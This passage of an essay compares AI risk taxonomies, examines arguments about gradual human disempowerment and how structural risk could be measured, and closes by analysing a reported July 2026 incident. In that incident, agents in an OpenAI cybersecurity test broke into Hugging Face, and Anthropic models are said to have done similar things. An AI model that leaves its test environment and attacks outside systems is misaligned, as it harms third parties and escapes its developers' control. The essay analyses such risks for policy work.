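Other researchers have since drawn up their own lists. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, and Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks to society as a whole. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence for governments.

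| List | Categories | Where structural risk sits | What the authors do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Mainly in the AI race | Propose safety regulation and international cooperation |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility, AI with bigger effects than expected, AI with worse effects than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation, state weaponisation | Mainly in diffusion of responsibility | Describe how it could happen and treat it as a main type |
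| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | In a category of its own | Define it, then set it aside |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Partly in systemic risks | Review evidence on jobs and on human autonomy |

None of the four has a category called "accidents". Critch and Russell sort risks by who is accountable, and their "wilful indifference" covers the developer Krueger had in mind, who lets harm happen as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Shah and colleagues split accidents by what the AI system knows. They call it a mistake if a system running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and misalignment if the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. They define knowing very broadly, to include biases a system has learned as a kind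 of instinct.

Hendrycks and his colleagues gave competition its own category but also described how it contributes to the others. A company in a race might spend less on security, making it easier for a criminal to obtain one of its models. Whether readers classify this case as malicious use or as part of the AI race affects whether they focus on the criminal or the company's security budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies risks more by where the harm appears. Its "systemic risks" include effects on the labour market regardless of the incentives that produced them, so the term overlaps with "structural risk" but does not mean the same thing.

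DeepMind's paper sets aside structural risk, a category Dafoe had helped to invent. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented the harm. They group risks by the kind of remedy that works, but they say that structural risks often need a separate approach for each case. By that standard, structural risk is hardly a group, because its members share only the fact that no single change would prevent them.

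The paper gives a sensible reason for leaving these risks out, which is that they often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot easily create. Its safety plan therefore mostly covers what one company can do alone. The paper warns that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety and asks for wider agreement on standards, but leaves that work to others. It does offer them some technical help, because if engineers can train a model to follow a loosely worded rule, a government can write such rules and expect developers to apply them.

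Other researchers have tried to avoid a single list. *The AI risk repository* (2024) classifies causes separately from harms. For causes, it records which entity acted, whether the act was intentional, and when in the system's life the risk arose. This works well for fraud but less well for a race, where no one entity's action explains the result. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds dimensions, including whether one agent or many are involved and whether the chain of events is linear. It describes a gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear, which leaves open whether it counts as an accident.

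### Gradual disempowerment

The most detailed structural argument since 2019 concerns that gradual loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger co-authored, argues that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation even if AI improved slowly and no system plotted against them.

They began by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The other is that economies and governments depend on people. A shopper can buy coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas benefit from supplying it, and she can pay them mainly because someone needs her work too. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. Every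 modern economy so far has depended on people in this way, so the importance of that dependence is easy to overlook.

The argument then proceeds in steps:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work, including management and government.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and states face similar pressure.
3. Economies and governments therefore depend less on people and have less reason to meet their needs.
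4. Those who gain economically use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.
5. Eventually people can no longer direct resources or decisions, and may not be able to secure even basic necessities.

Expectations alone can speed this up. If students think machines will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers who can't find skilled people have more reason to automate.

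Kulveit and colleagues distinguished relative from absolute disempowerment. The relative form could look like prosperity. If the economy grew tenfold while workers' share of income fell from 60 percent to 10 percent, total wages would rise by two-thirds. People could buy more than before, but they would direct a much smaller part of what the economy produces. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even basic goods become unaffordable.

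Dafoe's concern about value erosion was about what competitors give up to keep up, while Kulveit and colleagues were concerned with institutions that no longer need people. They also departed from Christiano, whose story depended on a technical failure, by arguing that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. The agency test gives a clear result here as well, since a manager who refuses to automate may lose her company's customers to a rival, and automation would continue without her.

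The weakest step is the inference that people who lose economic power will also lose political power. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes are often less accountable, which supports the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state with strong institutions can keep serving people even when much of its money doesn't come from their work. However, Norway still needs its people for nearly everything else, including its police and army. Voters' ability to keep control would depend partly on securing a share of the wealth, and rules to protect their influence, before they lost their bargaining power.

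*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines another assumption it finds in several accounts of this kind, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This could be wrong if mass unemployment caused a depression or a revolt that halted investment in AI. Such an interruption might not restore people's influence, but it would give them more time to respond.

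Kulveit and colleagues offered some proposals but admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reaches a related conclusion from a pathway based on their scenario, in which capable AI leads to widespread use and then to lost jobs. Much of the protection has to come late in that pathway, by managing how AI enters the economy and making sure that people can still meet their needs, and an AI laboratory has little control over either.

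### Whether structural risk can be measured

If structural risk is a real category, researchers ought to be able to say whether it is growing. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, made the most systematic attempt to find out how. Kyle Kilian began with Clarke and Whittlestone's distinction and added feedback loops:

| Kilian's category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | Existing norms or incentives make a dangerous use of AI more likely | A habit of sharing code leads developers to release a model with an undiscovered flaw |
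| Antecedent AI system causes | AI changes society in a way that leads to harm | Social media algorithms push users towards more extreme material |
| Deleterious feedback loops | Cause and effect strengthen each other | China's merging of civilian and military research increases American distrust, the United States restricts chips, and China speeds up its own chip-making |

He admitted that it is hard to decide which cause comes first, because each can lead to the other. His paper describes a race between AI companies, for instance, as both a structural cause and a feedback loop. His categories are more useful for tracing how a risk develops than for counting risks.

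Kilian named trust, power and incentives as the forces behind all three, and proposed an index to track them. It would score a country or the world on how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have adopted it, how well policy is keeping up, and how dependent people have become on it. Some of the data already exist, but experts would have to turn press reports about military AI into numbers. Analysts could then use the scores in a simulation where companies, governments and criminals follow simple rules, and run it thousands of times to see which policies make trouble less likely.

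Kilian accepted that any such measurement would be imprecise, but the larger problem is that countries needing different policies could get the same score. Suppose an analyst scores each of the four dimensions from 1 to 10, with 10 the most worrying, and averages them. A country that adopts AI quickly under strict rules might score 9, 9, 1 and 5. One that adopts it slowly with almost no rules but is already very dependent on it might score 3, 3, 9 and 9. Both average 6. The index would also rise when hospitals adopted a reliable diagnostic tool, because the index measures change more directly than danger.

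Particular mechanisms are easier to measure than structural risk as a whole. If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, workers' share of income should fall as AI takes over their tasks, and wage taxes should make up a smaller share of government revenue. If racing makes developers careless, their safety tests should get shorter when a rival is about to release a model. Evidence could count against either claim, but not against the claim that AI risk in general is structural, because researchers haven't agreed on where the category ends. Krueger's "large majority" is therefore a way of pointing to what he thinks readers neglect, not a quantity that anyone could check. Used this broadly, the term works as a reminder to look for incentives, which is close to how Clarke and Whittlestone wanted people to use it.

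### The same risks and different policies

People who accept similar categories can still disagree about what to do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI, like electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies, to take a long time to change how people work, and they opposed many of the controls that people worried about superintelligence tend to favour.

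Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that competition can make companies neglect safety, but thought this was an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences, until inspections, liability and labelling changed that. They therefore recommended separate rules for each industry.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example was the self-driving car industry, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also used. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was preparing to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believed that safety helped cause success. A handful of companies is too few to establish that, and Cruise fell behind partly because regulators punished it. The example is better evidence that rules can make safety profitable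 than that a market will do so on its own. They acknowledged that social media had gone worse, partly because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a car.

They saw less reason to expect a race between countries, since people who live near a badly run AI system suffer most of its accidents. They compared this to nuclear power, where fear of local accidents led to opposition at home rather than an arms race. But they left out military AI, where Dafoe's argument about international competition is strongest.

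On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that developers could make a model that refuses every harmful request, because a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They preferred to strengthen email filters, web browsers and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the message. They called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They gave more weight to inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press.

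They recommended resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They rejected nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and fails badly if a model leaks. They acknowledged that making AI widely available may help people defend themselves against one another but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) found a similar tension within technical safety. They argued that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse because they make a system more useful to whoever controls it, though they thought some approaches to alignment would in principle avoid this.

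Much of this disagreement is about whether the past is a good guide. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is logically correct but gives no positive reason to expect a break from the past. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and that the American government is bad at this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, which helps explain why it attracts politicians even where it would work less well.

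### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and the incident is a practical test of the categories. From the accident perspective, the agents did something OpenAI had not intended, and the remedies are technical. OpenAI could isolate its test systems better and monitor its agents closely enough to stop any that leave the test.

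In DeepMind's terms, the break-in was a mistake if the agents didn't know that OpenAI would object, and misalignment if they did. Agents that didn't know need clearer limits, but agents that knew and went ahead may ignore them.

The misuse perspective explains little about why the attack on Hugging Face happened, because nobody told the agents to do it. It is more relevant to future attacks. If agents could do this without instructions, a criminal with similar agents could do it on purpose, and better isolation inside OpenAI would not prevent that. Hugging Face needed good defences whether or not anyone intended the attack. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for protecting the likely targets. The incident fits less well with their expectation that a system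 would reveal bad behaviour in low-stakes tests before anyone trusted it with more, because the test itself harmed an outsider.

The structural perspective is harder to apply. OpenAI ran all the agents, and better controls there could have prevented the break-in, so it doesn't meet DeepMind's definition of a structural risk. There is a stronger case for looking beyond OpenAI because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during badly configured tests. The two rivals' similar errors may have a shared cause, which could be pressure to test and release models quickly, or that nobody yet knows how to contain such capable agents. To tell which, investigators would need to know whether either company had shortened its security checks to save time or rejected a safer test because it would cause delay.

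Whichever category applied, OpenAI first had to contain its agents and Hugging Face had to secure its systems. The measures needed after that depend on the cause. If it was ignorance, companies could prevent many repeats by promptly telling one another what had gone wrong. If it was competition, they would also need isolation standards that apply to every developer and inspectors who can check compliance, since a company that chose on its own to test more slowly would still lose time to its rivals.
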